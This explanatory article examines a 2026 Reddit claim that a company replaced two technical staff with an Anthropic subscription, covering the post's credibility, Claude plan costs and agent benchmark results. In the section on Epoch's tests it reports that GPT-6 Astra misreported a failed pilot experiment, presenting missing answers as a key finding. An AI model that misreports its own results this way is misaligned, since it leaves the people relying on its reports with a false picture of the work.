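# The October 2026 Reddit claim that a company replaced its IT staff with an Anthropic subscription

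## What the Reddit post claims and how far it can be trusted

In October 2026, a Reddit user wrote that their employer had laid off two long-serving employees, the user and the lead developer, and replaced their roles with an Anthropic subscription. Reddit is a discussion site where most people write under invented names. Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) developer, and a subscription gives a company paid access to its Claude models.

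No copy of the post or press report about it has surfaced. Its title, exact date, forum and replies are therefore unknown, as is whether the poster later gave an update or the employer responded. The employer's name, country, size and line of business are also unknown, as are the two workers' years of service, the poster's exact job title (something in IT) and the kind of subscription the company bought.

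Of these gaps, the most important is whether any other technical staff stayed on. The company's size also matters, as does the country, which determines which employment law applies. If a team of six lost two people and the other four now use Claude to cover their work, the change is much less surprising than the post suggests. If the two were the whole department, there may be nobody left who can check whether Claude's work is right. The claim as it has been passed on fits both situations.

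### Anthropic, Claude and the two jobs

Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that can read and write prose and computer code after training on very large amounts of text. People use it through a chat app, a coding tool called Claude Code, or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests.

Whether the company uses Claude as a chatbot or as an agent matters a good deal to a claim about replacing staff. Bucknell University's *Beyond Prompting* (2026), a workshop announcement, describes agentic AI as systems that plan, make decisions and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, where older tools answered one prompt at a time. Its examples include running and debugging code, managing files and sending email. If a company's order form stops working, a chatbot can suggest likely causes, while an agent with access to the company's code can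 reproduce the fault, change the code and rerun the tests. Someone still has to grant that access, set the task and decide whether to accept the result, and people vary a lot in how carefully they make that decision.

Anthropic is an extreme case of working this way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees had begun building tools just to monitor the agents. Over the same period a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring went to junior technical positions, which is different from dismissing a lead developer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a poor guide to a company that had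 perhaps two technical people. But the reading load is relevant to the Reddit claim, because after the layoffs either somebody still has to read what the agents produce or it goes unread.

A lead developer is the programmer who decides how to build a company's software and is responsible for the result. An IT worker maintains the machines, networks, accounts and business programs, which includes setting up new laptops, resetting passwords, making backups and fixing servers that fail on a weekend. In a small company the two jobs overlap. People in both jobs also build up undocumented knowledge of the company's systems, such as why the invoicing program must never restart on the last day of the month. Two people with long tenures would probably have had a lot of it.

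### Four claims in one

The statement that a company replaced two people with a subscription packs together several claims, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. The company laid off two people, the poster and the lead developer.
2. The company pays for an Anthropic subscription.
3. The subscription now does the work that the two people did.
4. The subscription is the reason the company dismissed them.

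Almost any combination of these could be true. A company short of money might let two people go and only afterwards buy Claude to help make up for the loss. Claude might then cover most of their work, although it had nothing to do with the decision. Or management might dismiss two people because it expects Claude to take over their work, and find by the spring that it can't. The poster would then be right about why they lost the job, even though the subscription had not replaced anyone.

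The poster knows about some of the four claims much more directly than others. They know about their own dismissal first-hand, and probably about the lead developer's, since the two presumably talked. They could also know about the subscription first-hand, since someone who worked in IT may well have set up the Anthropic accounts or seen the invoice, but a manager could equally have mentioned it in the meeting.

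The poster would find it much harder to know whether Claude now does the work, because they are no longer at the company and would depend on former colleagues for information. If the post went up within days of the dismissal, nobody could have known yet, because the problems caused when experienced technical staff leave, such as an untested backup or an expired certificate, often take months to show.

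At best, the poster knows what reason management gave for the layoffs. Employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, a practice known as AI washing. They can also have motives for not mentioning AI when it did play a part. The worker may also have heard no reason and inferred one because the layoffs came after the subscription.

Workers seem to draw this inference often. O'Bannon (2026), in *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, reported on a survey in which just over half of laid-off workers thought AI had contributed to the loss of their job. Those who suspected it outnumbered those whose employer had told them so by nine percentage points. If the 53% is the sum of the two groups, about 31% suspected it and 22% had been told. The suspicion may often be correct, but someone who writes that AI took their job could belong to either group, and in the October case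 it is unclear which.

### What an anonymous post can establish

Strictly, an anonymous post establishes that somebody wrote it. How much further it should move a reader depends on how much likelier the post would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the usual notation of probability theory:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(post | claim true) / P(post | claim false)

The post is much more reliable on some claims than on others. It is decent evidence that the layoffs happened. If they didn't, the poster made them up. People do make things up on Reddit, but most who write about losing a job have probably lost one, and layoffs are common. The post is about as good evidence for the subscription, since plenty of companies pay for Claude and an IT worker is well placed to know.

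If the claim that Claude does the work is false, the post most likely came from a sincere worker whose manager was too optimistic, rather than from a hoaxer. That worker would write the same post as if the claim were true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the post should barely change a reader's view of Claude's abilities. The claim about the reason for the dismissal falls somewhere in between. Employers who cut jobs because of AI are presumably more likely to cite AI than employers who cut them for other reasons, but the difference may be modest.

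Reddit's voting system probably makes this problem a little worse. Users are more likely to upvote a story about software taking two people's jobs than one about a company losing a contract, so stories of the first kind look more common than they are.

None of this counts against the poster's honesty, since people have ordinary reasons to hide their names. TechSpot's *Engineer says Claude Code has made his job "soul-sucking"* (2026) describes an engineer who wrote about his work under the username voxium, without naming the company, because he feared reprisal from his employer. A laid-off worker may be waiting for severance pay, or may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Still, anonymity makes it easy to lie and hard for others to check the claim.

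Press coverage would have added less credibility than one might expect. The Daily Dot's *ServiceNow Employees Are Leaving Amid Layoffs and AI Push, Redditors Claim* (2026) retold a post of October 19, 2026 from a forum about ServiceNow, a business software company. The poster wrote that employees were leaving voluntarily, in addition to those the company had laid off, and blamed a group of newly hired executives. They declined to give specific examples, to protect employees. The post had 174 upvotes and 48 comments when the article appeared three days later, so a post did not need much attention to be covered. The Daily Dot said it could not verify the claims or confirm anyone's identity or employment history.

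Even so, that poster usefully named the employer, ServiceNow. Other people who said they had worked there could then join in, and one, who claimed between five and ten years at the company, described resigning earlier in the year. People who thought the account unfair could also have said so, which nobody can do when a story leaves the company unnamed.

### What would corroborate it

Each part of the claim needs different evidence. A termination letter would show that the layoff happened and might give the employer's stated reason. An invoice from Anthropic would show the subscription. Evidence of whether Claude does the work could come from someone still at the company some months later, or from checking whether the company had started advertising for a developer again. The employer's name would help with all of these, because a reporter could then ask the company.

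A colleague's account is useful only if we know who the colleague is. In June 2026, a contractor using the name goatwrangler described losing a client in *My client is replacing me with Claude for all DevOps/infra*, a post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. ("DevOps" and "infra" refer to running servers and putting new software onto them.) About twelve minutes later, the story was confirmed by a second account, whose owner claimed to be a software engineer who worked under goatwrangler and had been there. This may well be true, but one person can open two accounts in a few minutes, and even a real employee of the poster is hardly an independent witness.

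The same thread shows how much a short version can leave out. The title gives the impression that the client dropped the contractor in favour of Claude. In the contractor's account, the client had used Claude to write a new feature and a series of fixes, and the websites went up and down for over a week until the contractor undid the changes. A week later, the client produced a new server setup the same way, along with a plan to move everything onto it. goatwrangler then "chose not to support the new direction", and the client carried on alone. That reads more like a falling-out over Claude than a dismissal. Someone who saw only the title would have got the cause at least partly wrong, and the October post exists only in a short version.

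Documents have also become weaker evidence. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a developer at a large food-delivery company wrote that it gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld better-paid orders from those who seemed most desperate for work. The post drew tens of thousands of upvotes. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the poster for proof. The poster sent a long technical paper that looked like internal research and a picture of an employee badge. Newton ran the picture through Gemini, Google's AI model, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output. The badge was fake, and the paper also appeared to be written by AI.

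Someone can now fake a long, plausible internal report in a few minutes, so the effort it would once have taken is no longer a good reason to believe one. If the October poster produced a photograph of a termination letter, it would therefore count for less than the employer's confirmation that the letter was real. The food-delivery hoaxer was exposed only because he supplied evidence that Newton could examine. A poster who offers no documents doesn't run that risk, so the fact that nobody has exposed the October post as a hoax is only weak evidence that it is true.

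### Similar accounts from 2026

Similar claims preceded the October one. In July 2026 a viral Reddit post said that a mid-sized software company had dismissed over 90% of its developers because Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had made work more efficient. According to the post, eight developers remained, and executives had said the model could handle most tasks. If eight people are less than a tenth of the original team, the company must have had more than 80 developers and dismissed more than 72. That many people could confirm or deny the July claim, compared with two for the October claim, so the July claim is in principle easier to check.

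The story entered the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries. The OECD's *AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs* consists of a machine-written summary and a machine-written justification for classing the case as an "AI incident", the monitor's category for harm that has occurred. The justification acknowledges that the information is "unverified and anonymous" but still counts the job losses as real harm, on the ground that the description clearly ties them to the use of the model. It also calls them a violation of labour rights, without naming a law or country.

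The classification rests on what the poster alleged. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but a reader who sees the case there could easily mistake it for a finding. The listing gave an anonymous story a respectable source to cite without adding any evidence for it, and the same could happen with the October story.

A Reddit post from May 2026 made a smaller claim. A worker reported hearing that a subscription to ChatGPT, the chatbot of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, could replace them. The worker could know at first hand whether somebody said this, but a manager might say it in a pay negotiation, or in a bad temper, with no plan to act on it. If the October poster's belief about why the company let them go rests on a similar remark, it has little support.

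The strongest of these accounts is a signed essay in the Oakland Review of Books, *How AI replaced me* (Uchino-Beach, 2026). Uchino-Beach describes losing a job as a customer success manager at an education technology company, which involved helping school districts use the software they had bought. After about six months of smaller cuts, the company let 40 people go at once, about 20% of its workforce. An hour after Uchino-Beach's dismissal, the chief executive told the whole company in a seven-minute meeting that the leadership was "replacing these roles with AI", reading from a script written by Claude.

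A story is easier to check when its author is named. In *How AI Replaced Me*, Rowlands (2026) recommended the essay under its author's full name to readers of Longreads, a site that collects long articles. In *How AI replaced me*, a commentary for people who work in online learning, Downes (2026) pointed out that Uchino-Beach never names the employer and guessed which company it was. The guess doesn't confirm the company's identity, but a reporter who has the author's name could trace the work history, identify the company and ask its chief executive about the quotation. Uchino-Beach's reputation is also at risk if the quotation is wrong.

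The account also includes an employer's stated reason, which the October claim lacks. The script was addressed to the remaining staff, around 160 people, any of whom could dispute the wording. Uchino-Beach had already lost the job by then, so may have heard the wording from former colleagues. The account is good evidence that the company gave AI as its reason, but weaker evidence that AI was the actual reason, largely because Uchino-Beach also reports that sales had fallen from the year before, customers were unhappy with the product, and the company was missing its own deadlines. A company with those problems might have cut a fifth of its staff anyway.

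On the other hand, the company was enthusiastic about AI well before the layoffs. It began pushing to become an "AI-first" company at the end of 2025, when it told staff to run documents through Claude and use an AI notetaker in meetings. Staff later had to schedule AI tasks and build their own AI dashboards. In April the chief executive introduced an app he had made with AI to track what each employee got done every week. There is some evidence for both explanations, and both could be true. Neither easily explains why the layoffs came days before the busiest part of the company's year.

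Uchino-Beach gives a specific reason to doubt that AI could do the job. The software provided slides for teachers to show in lessons. In one district, teachers had stopped using the slides because they knew the lessons well, which was a good sign. In a second, the slides went unused because nobody cared about the curriculum. In a third, teachers displayed the slides but ignored the curriculum, so the usage figures looked healthy despite the poor teaching. A system with only usage data would treat the first two districts alike and rank the third above both. Telling them apart required talking to the people involved. Someone who has just lost a job has an interest in believing that it needed a human, and an AI system with access to more than usage data might do better. But this is a specific account of what the work required, and nobody has one for the two jobs in the Reddit post. Months after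 the layoff, Uchino-Beach was still unsure whether AI could do the work, and former colleagues' comments suggested that the company was unsure too.

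## What an Anthropic subscription provides and what it costs

"An Anthropic subscription" could mean a $20-a-month plan or a contract with no upper limit on the bill. Cheap and expensive plans give access to much the same tools. They differ mainly in how much work Claude does before it stops or costs extra.

### The plans on sale

As of late 2026, Anthropic sells three paid plans to individuals. AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*, a third-party guide, lists Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200. Max allows five times as much use as Pro, and Ultra ten times as much per week. According to Anthropic, all three include Claude Code, so even Pro gives a company an agent as well as a chatbot.

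Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* directs organisations to the Team and Enterprise plans instead, but a small company could easily pay for an individual plan with the company card. It would then have no central billing or overview of who uses Claude for what. Unless the user opted out, Anthropic could also train its models on the company's conversations, which it does not do by default on the business plans.

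The Team plan is the obvious choice for a small company. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, it covers 2 to 150 seats, and in the US a standard seat costs $25 a month and a premium seat $125, or $20 and $100 with annual billing. Claude can connect to the company's email, Slack messages and GitHub code, and an administrator can cap spending. Premium seats have five times the usage allowance of standard seats and include Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable series, for up to half of the weekly allowance. People on standard seats pay extra for Fable, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains.

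Each Team seat belongs to one named person, who can't share it or pass on unused allowance. The company therefore buys access for someone who still works there. If the two dismissed workers were the whole technical department, that person might be the owner or an office manager.

Staff can use Claude without a named seat. They can send it requests in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* describes how that work is billed to the organisation instead of an individual. A company can also call Claude from its own software through the programming interface, but someone would need to write and maintain that software.

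Enterprise, the plan for larger organisations, has a minimum of 20 seats if bought online or 50 through Anthropic's sales staff, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Morph, a software vendor, gives the price as $20 per seat per month, billed annually. A company that wanted Enterprise for two people would have to buy 20 seats, which would cost $4,800 a year before using Claude at all. Enterprise includes audit logs, which the Team plan lacks. These record what users did and which data they opened, and might be especially useful to a company that has just dismissed the people most likely to notice a strange change to its systems.

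| Plan | Monthly price (US) | Use included |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | Baseline |
| Max | $100 | 5 times Pro |
| Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro per week |
| Team, standard seat | $25 ($20 billed annually) | 1.25 times Pro per session |
| Team, premium seat | $125 ($100 billed annually) | 6.25 times Pro per session |
| Enterprise seat | $20, billed annually | None; the company pays for all use |
| Programming interface | No seat fee | None; the company pays for all use |

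### Why the same work can cost $100 or $1,000

Under usage-based billing, Anthropic charges by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding tasks, at $4 per million tokens the model reads and $20 per million it writes. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5.

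At these rates a single task looks almost free. Anthropic's own example is a one-hour coding session with the slightly dearer Opus 5, which reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000:

50,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 15,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 + $0.08 = $0.705

The eight cents is a charge for running the session. Actual use is much heavier. Anthropic says Claude Code costs its business customers an average of about $13 per developer for each day they use it, which is more than the cost of 18 such sessions, and $150 to $250 per developer each month.

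Much of the cost comes from rereading, because Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every request, including each time it uses a tool. Anthropic keeps recent history in a cache and, for Opus 5.5, charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread it. In a session with 200,000 tokens of history, the history therefore adds about 4 cents to the cost of a one-line question. Once the cache has expired, Claude has to process and store the history again at $5 per million tokens, which adds $1 instead. For customers who pay by use, the cache lasts five minutes by default, so a longer break can make the next question about 25 times as expensive.

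A dollar for one request is not much, but an agent can send hundreds of requests a day, and several agents can run at once. Anthropic estimates that when each agent in a team plans its work before starting, the team uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session.

Customers on a flat plan see none of this on their bill. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI while paying each of them $100. The Anthropic usage would have cost about $1,020 on an Enterprise plan, including the seat. It is therefore hard to tell how much work Claude does for somebody who "spends $1,000 a month on Claude" without knowing which plan they are on.

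Anthropic limits how much customers can use a subscription. In a July 2025 announcement quoted by Willison (2025), it said one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. In August it introduced weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for it to reset or buy usage credits, which Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes as a switch to pay-as-you-go pricing. The flat price therefore covers usage only up to the limit. If a small company leaves usage credits off, it knows its maximum bill in advance, but Claude may stop working during the workweek until the limit resets.

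### Two salaries against the bill

The October poster's pay and the lead developer's pay are unknown. If each cost the company $150,000 a year, including benefits and employer's taxes, the two together cost $25,000 a month. The $150,000 is an illustrative figure and would be far too high in many countries.

| Spending on Claude | Per month | Per year | Share of the two workers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
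| One Pro plan | $20 | $240 | 0.1% |
| One standard Team seat | $25 | $300 | 0.1% |
| One Max plan | $100 | $1,200 | 0.4% |
| One premium Team seat | $125 | $1,500 | 0.5% |
| One Ultra plan | $200 | $2,400 | 0.8% |
| Two premium Team seats | $250 | $3,000 | 1% |
| Heavy usage-based billing | $1,000 | $12,000 | 4% |
| Extreme usage-based billing | $10,000 | $120,000 | 40% |

The Team rows use monthly billing, and the plan requires at least two seats. On any of the flat plans, the subscription costs very little compared with two salaries, so the company would hardly have needed to dismiss anyone to afford it.

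The company would save nothing if its Anthropic bill reached $25,000 a month, which is 100 times the top of the range Anthropic gives for the average cost per developer. That much would buy 1.25 billion tokens of Opus 5.5 output a month, or more than 900 million words. If the two workers had cost half as much, the company would break even at $12,500, and a $10,000 bill would use up 80% of what it saved on them.

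But the largest cost probably isn't on Anthropic's invoice. Somebody has to tell Claude what to do and check the result, and that person's time costs money too. If they cost the company as much as each of the dismissed workers did, then:

monthly saving = $25,000 − U − f × $12,500

U is the monthly bill for Claude, and f is the share of a full-time job spent directing it. At ten hours in a 40-hour week, f is 0.25 and the time costs $3,125 a month, 12.5 times the price of two premium seats. The saving then disappears if the Claude bill reaches $21,875.

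Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their week to read their agents' output, which would put f at 0.5 and the cost at $6,250. If directing Claude takes all of one person's time, the company has replaced one person instead of two, and the saving disappears once the bill reaches $12,500.

For a small company on a flat plan, savings depend far more on f than on Anthropic's prices. f is also the number a manager is most likely to underestimate, because the hours come out of somebody's existing job and nobody bills for them. An owner who spends evenings asking Claude why the backup failed may well count those hours as free.

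The calculation also leaves out severance pay and the fees of any contractor called in when something breaks. It assumes that Claude can do the work the two employees did. If Claude can't, some of the savings come from leaving that work undone.

### What large customers did in October 2026

The news that month gave a very different impression of what Claude costs. Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* that the consulting company had announced internally that it would centrally fund $29 of Claude use per person each month from October 1. Employees who needed more had to find a project or team to charge it to. One employee wrote that their use had exceeded $500 a month for some time, and another, who was building a tool for several clients, put theirs at $500 to $1,000. A third had lost access altogether.

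The policy was less strict than the headline suggests. Employees could exceed $29 if a project paid, and those on Accenture's premium plan had $250 of use a week, or nearly $1,100 a month. Accenture disputed the reports. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, quotes its statement to Forbes that it had not set a firm monthly limit and that the $29 illustrated "one part of the funding approach". That is consistent with most of what Cox described, though it would not have helped an employee whose project had no budget for Claude.

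Other large customers were also cutting back. Microsoft reportedly lowered the monthly limit per employee in one division from $100,000 to about $10,000, and the number of people using Claude Code at Meta reportedly halved to about 30,000. Neither figure shows what a typical employee spent. Nearly everyone could have spent a few hundred dollars under the $100,000 limit, and Meta's staff may have moved to another tool.

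The cuts had begun earlier in the year. ITPro's *What we're seeing right now is just rapid escalation* reported that Uber had spent its entire AI budget in four months before it capped employees at $1,500 a month. The cap applies to each coding tool. Willison calculated that two tools used to the limit would cost Uber $36,000 a year per engineer, about 11% of the median pay package for its US software engineers. Uber would spend that money in addition to the engineers' pay, whereas the October poster's company supposedly bought a subscription in place of its IT staff.

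404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* found at least one big company where AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. ITPro also repeated a report that an unnamed company had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude after forgetting to set limits.

These figures are a poor guide to a company that had two technical people. The totals are large partly because so many employees use the tools, sometimes for trivial work. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes leaked audio in which Accenture was trying to stop non-technical staff from using tokens on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Companies with thousands of users also exceed the Team plan's 150-seat limit, and new Enterprise contracts charge for every token. A company with a handful of users can stay on seats with a flat price.

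The small company might, however, use more of its allowance on each task. Anthropic traces unexpectedly high bills mostly to long sessions that nobody cleared and to Opus left on as the default model. It also warns that a vague request such as "improve this codebase" makes Claude read through large amounts of code, while a request that names the file and the change requires very little reading. Someone who takes over from a lead developer may not know which file to name, and so could use up a weekly allowance on work that would have taken the developer a fraction of it.

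### Depending on one supplier

Losing Claude could stop the work entirely at a company with no developers left, while Accenture employees can still write code without it. In April 2026, one company's 60 employees lost access to Claude, and Anthropic acknowledged faults that had lowered the quality of Claude Code's work.

Staff notice a loss of access within minutes. A company that still employs a developer keeps working, but more slowly. Without a developer, a broken order form stays broken until access returns or the company finds a contractor, who will be new to the code.

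A drop in quality is harder to spot, because bad code often runs. A programmer who reads each change may notice that Claude has begun to skip tests or patch symptoms instead of fixing their causes. Someone who accepts a change because the website still loads probably won't notice, and the defects can build up for weeks.

Billing rules cause more routine interruptions. Anthropic does not guarantee uninterrupted service on the Max plan and reserves the right to add further limits. On an Enterprise plan bought online, everyone shares one prepaid balance. When it reaches zero, Claude stops for the whole organisation until somebody with billing rights buys more, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. Automatic top-ups work with a credit card but not with a bank transfer.

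Spending caps have a similar effect. When a user reaches one, Claude finishes the current request and blocks the next, so a long task may stop partway. The work so far is safe, and an administrator can raise the cap, but an interruption is much more serious while moving a customer database to a new server than while writing a report.

A company can reduce some of these risks fairly cheaply. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their own cloud services and bill customers themselves, so an account there might keep working if Anthropic suspended the company's main one. It would not help if the fault lay in the model. A plan with a second AI developer would cover both cases. At the $100 a month that Willison pays OpenAI, it would cost 0.4% of the two workers' assumed pay. But somebody has to set up and test the alternative before it is needed, which is the sort of job the IT worker used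 to do.

Anthropic can also change its prices and plans. On July 19, 2026, it ended a promotion that had included Fable 5 in the weekly allowance, and people on Pro plans and standard Team seats then had to pay for it by use. It is also phasing out older Enterprise contracts whose seats came with an allowance, and those customers start paying for every token at their next renewal.

If Anthropic did the same to the Team plan, a heavy user's bill could rise from $250 to about $2,500 a month, based on Willison's tenfold gap. That would still be only a tenth of the two workers' assumed cost. A week without access during a busy period could easily do more harm than the price rise.

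The simplest precaution is to check who controls the account. On an Enterprise plan, only owners and people with billing permission can buy credits or raise a spending limit. If the IT worker was the only person with that access, and management closed the worker's email account on the day of the layoff without first transferring the role, the company may have nobody left who can restore Claude when credits run out or usage reaches the limit.

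## Whether Claude can do the work of a lead developer and an IT worker

The company saves money only if Claude can do what the two employees did. Claude can probably do many of their individual tasks, but it is less certain that it can do their whole jobs, because much of any job never appears on a list of tasks.

One IT task is renewing the security certificate that lets a customer's browser confirm it has reached the company's real website. The task has a clear end, and an agent can do it in minutes. The IT worker's job also includes knowing that the certificate exists and when it expires. Somebody is also responsible for it, and if it lapses and customers can't order for a day, that person has to explain why and stop it happening again. A company can hand Claude the renewal and even the reminder, but the responsibility passes to whoever is left at the company, sometimes without anybody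 telling them.

### Programming

Agents do best at programming tasks with a clear end point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete a large set of such tasks and times how long they take. It runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

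METR published its latest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon is now about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Claude is at least as good at programming as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts the company's newest model ahead on both programming tests it lists.

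METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who have never seen the code before. A change that takes a contractor a week might take someone who has worked on the system for ten years a day. So even though few of a lead developer's tasks take longer than a week, Claude may not be able to do most of them. A model that succeeds half the time overall can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that didn't know which tasks fell into which group would have to check everything.

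Extrapolating the trend is also risky. A year of work is about 50 times as long as a week, which is between five and six doublings, so at the current pace agents would go from week-long to year-long tasks in about 20 months. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

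Individual examples can be more impressive than the averages. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to migrate 50 million lines of code in one day, which Kuo says would have taken a whole team over two months. But Stripe employs many engineers who could specify and check the migration. It was also a single project, and somebody still had to maintain the code afterward.

Code that works can still be of poor quality. *SWE-bench* tests whether models can fix real faults in public software projects, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the projects' human maintainers rejected half of the AI changes that had passed its automatic tests, citing code quality and breaches of project conventions. The models were older than those on sale in October, so the share is probably lower now, but a company without a developer has nobody to review the code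 for these problems.

Controlled trials have measured how much faster developers work with AI than without it, which is a slightly different question from whether AI can do their jobs. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

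That result is far too old to be much evidence about Claude in October 2026. METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. The 2025 result may still be relevant in one respect, because the developers knew their projects so well that explaining a task to the AI and checking its answer could take longer than doing the work themselves. The tools are far better now, but a company that dismisses its lead developer still loses that knowledge.

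Even a large speed-up wouldn't show that Claude can do the job without a developer. If Claude doubled a developer's output, a company with two developers could keep one and get the same amount done. No trial has measured what happens when a company replaces all its developers with Claude.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether an agent can replace a worker, because it uses real freelance projects. It contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total and collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with a paid professional's and count the project as automated if the agent's is at least as good.

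The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. That is a large increase for 13 months, and opinions of these agents formed in 2025 are out of date.

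However, Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, after the Reddit post. The best earlier Claude model in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. If the company decided in October or earlier that Claude could do the two jobs, it was relying on models that matched a professional on about one freelance project in five. The same subscription has since become much more capable, so the company may have been lucky in its timing.

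The projects also match the two jobs poorly. Many involve 3D design, architecture, video or audio, which don't matter to a company that only needs its order form to keep working. The web app and data analysis projects are more relevant. Each project also ends when the freelancer delivers it, so the index doesn't measure whether a web app keeps working after delivery.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task without human help, and got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the standards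 Epoch sets for employees.

Epoch would have rejected all of those tasks or sent them back for revision, so 65% is less encouraging than it looks. The models did well on coding and data analysis but worse where they had to use judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. An agent that made the same kind of mistake while setting up a company's backups could check the wrong folder and report that the backups were working.

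*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newer models in November, and again none met the employee standard. There has still been progress on individual tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from early 2026, an agent copying an article to a website had serious trouble with the footnotes. By October, Epoch had dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and staff now partly automate that step. Claude seems likely to take over work at the Reddit poster's company in the same way, one task at a time as it becomes good enough at each.

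### A typical list of tasks

The post's list of duties is unknown, so the table gives tasks typical of the two roles in a small company, on the assumption that Claude has access to the systems it needs.

| Typical task | What a late-2026 agent can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Alone, for a clearly defined change | Saying what the change is for and accepting it |
| Reviewing code | Under direction | Judging whether the code will be easy to live with |
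| Deciding what to build | Not do it, though it can suggest options | The decision |
| Accounts and access | Under direction | Confirming who should have access to what |
| Backups | Alone, once someone has set them up | Deciding what the company can't afford to lose |
| Security updates | Under direction | Choosing when to restart and when to wait |
| Outages | Under direction | Anything physical, and choices about risk |
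| Suppliers | Under direction | Negotiating and signing |
| Helping colleagues | Alone for software questions, not for hardware | Replacing a broken laptop |

The ratings for code have the most evidence behind them. The ratings for backups and suppliers are inferred from how agents do on other work. Backups get a high rating mainly because ordinary software has run them on a schedule for decades, so an agent only has to check that they ran and try restoring one.

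It may be too harsh to say that Claude can't decide what to build. The evidence for that comes mostly from research tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Deciding whether an order form should accept gift vouchers is easier. In many small companies the owner already makes that decision, and the lead developer points out that vouchers will break the refund system. Claude could often spot this by reading the code, but the owner would have to think to ask.

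Managing employee accounts involves many systems. When an employee leaves, somebody has to close their email, remove them from the payroll software and change the password they shared with the warehouse. *AutomationBench* tests roughly this kind of work, which Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* describes as messy and spread across systems and departments. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on it and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. An agent that closes nine of a former employee's ten accounts may still leave the most important one open.

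Anthropic automatically sends many Fable queries about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, if its safeguards flag them. The safeguards are meant to prevent attacks, so routine security updates may seldom trigger them. But a company that asks whether someone has broken into its server could get its answer from the older model, even though that question is more serious.

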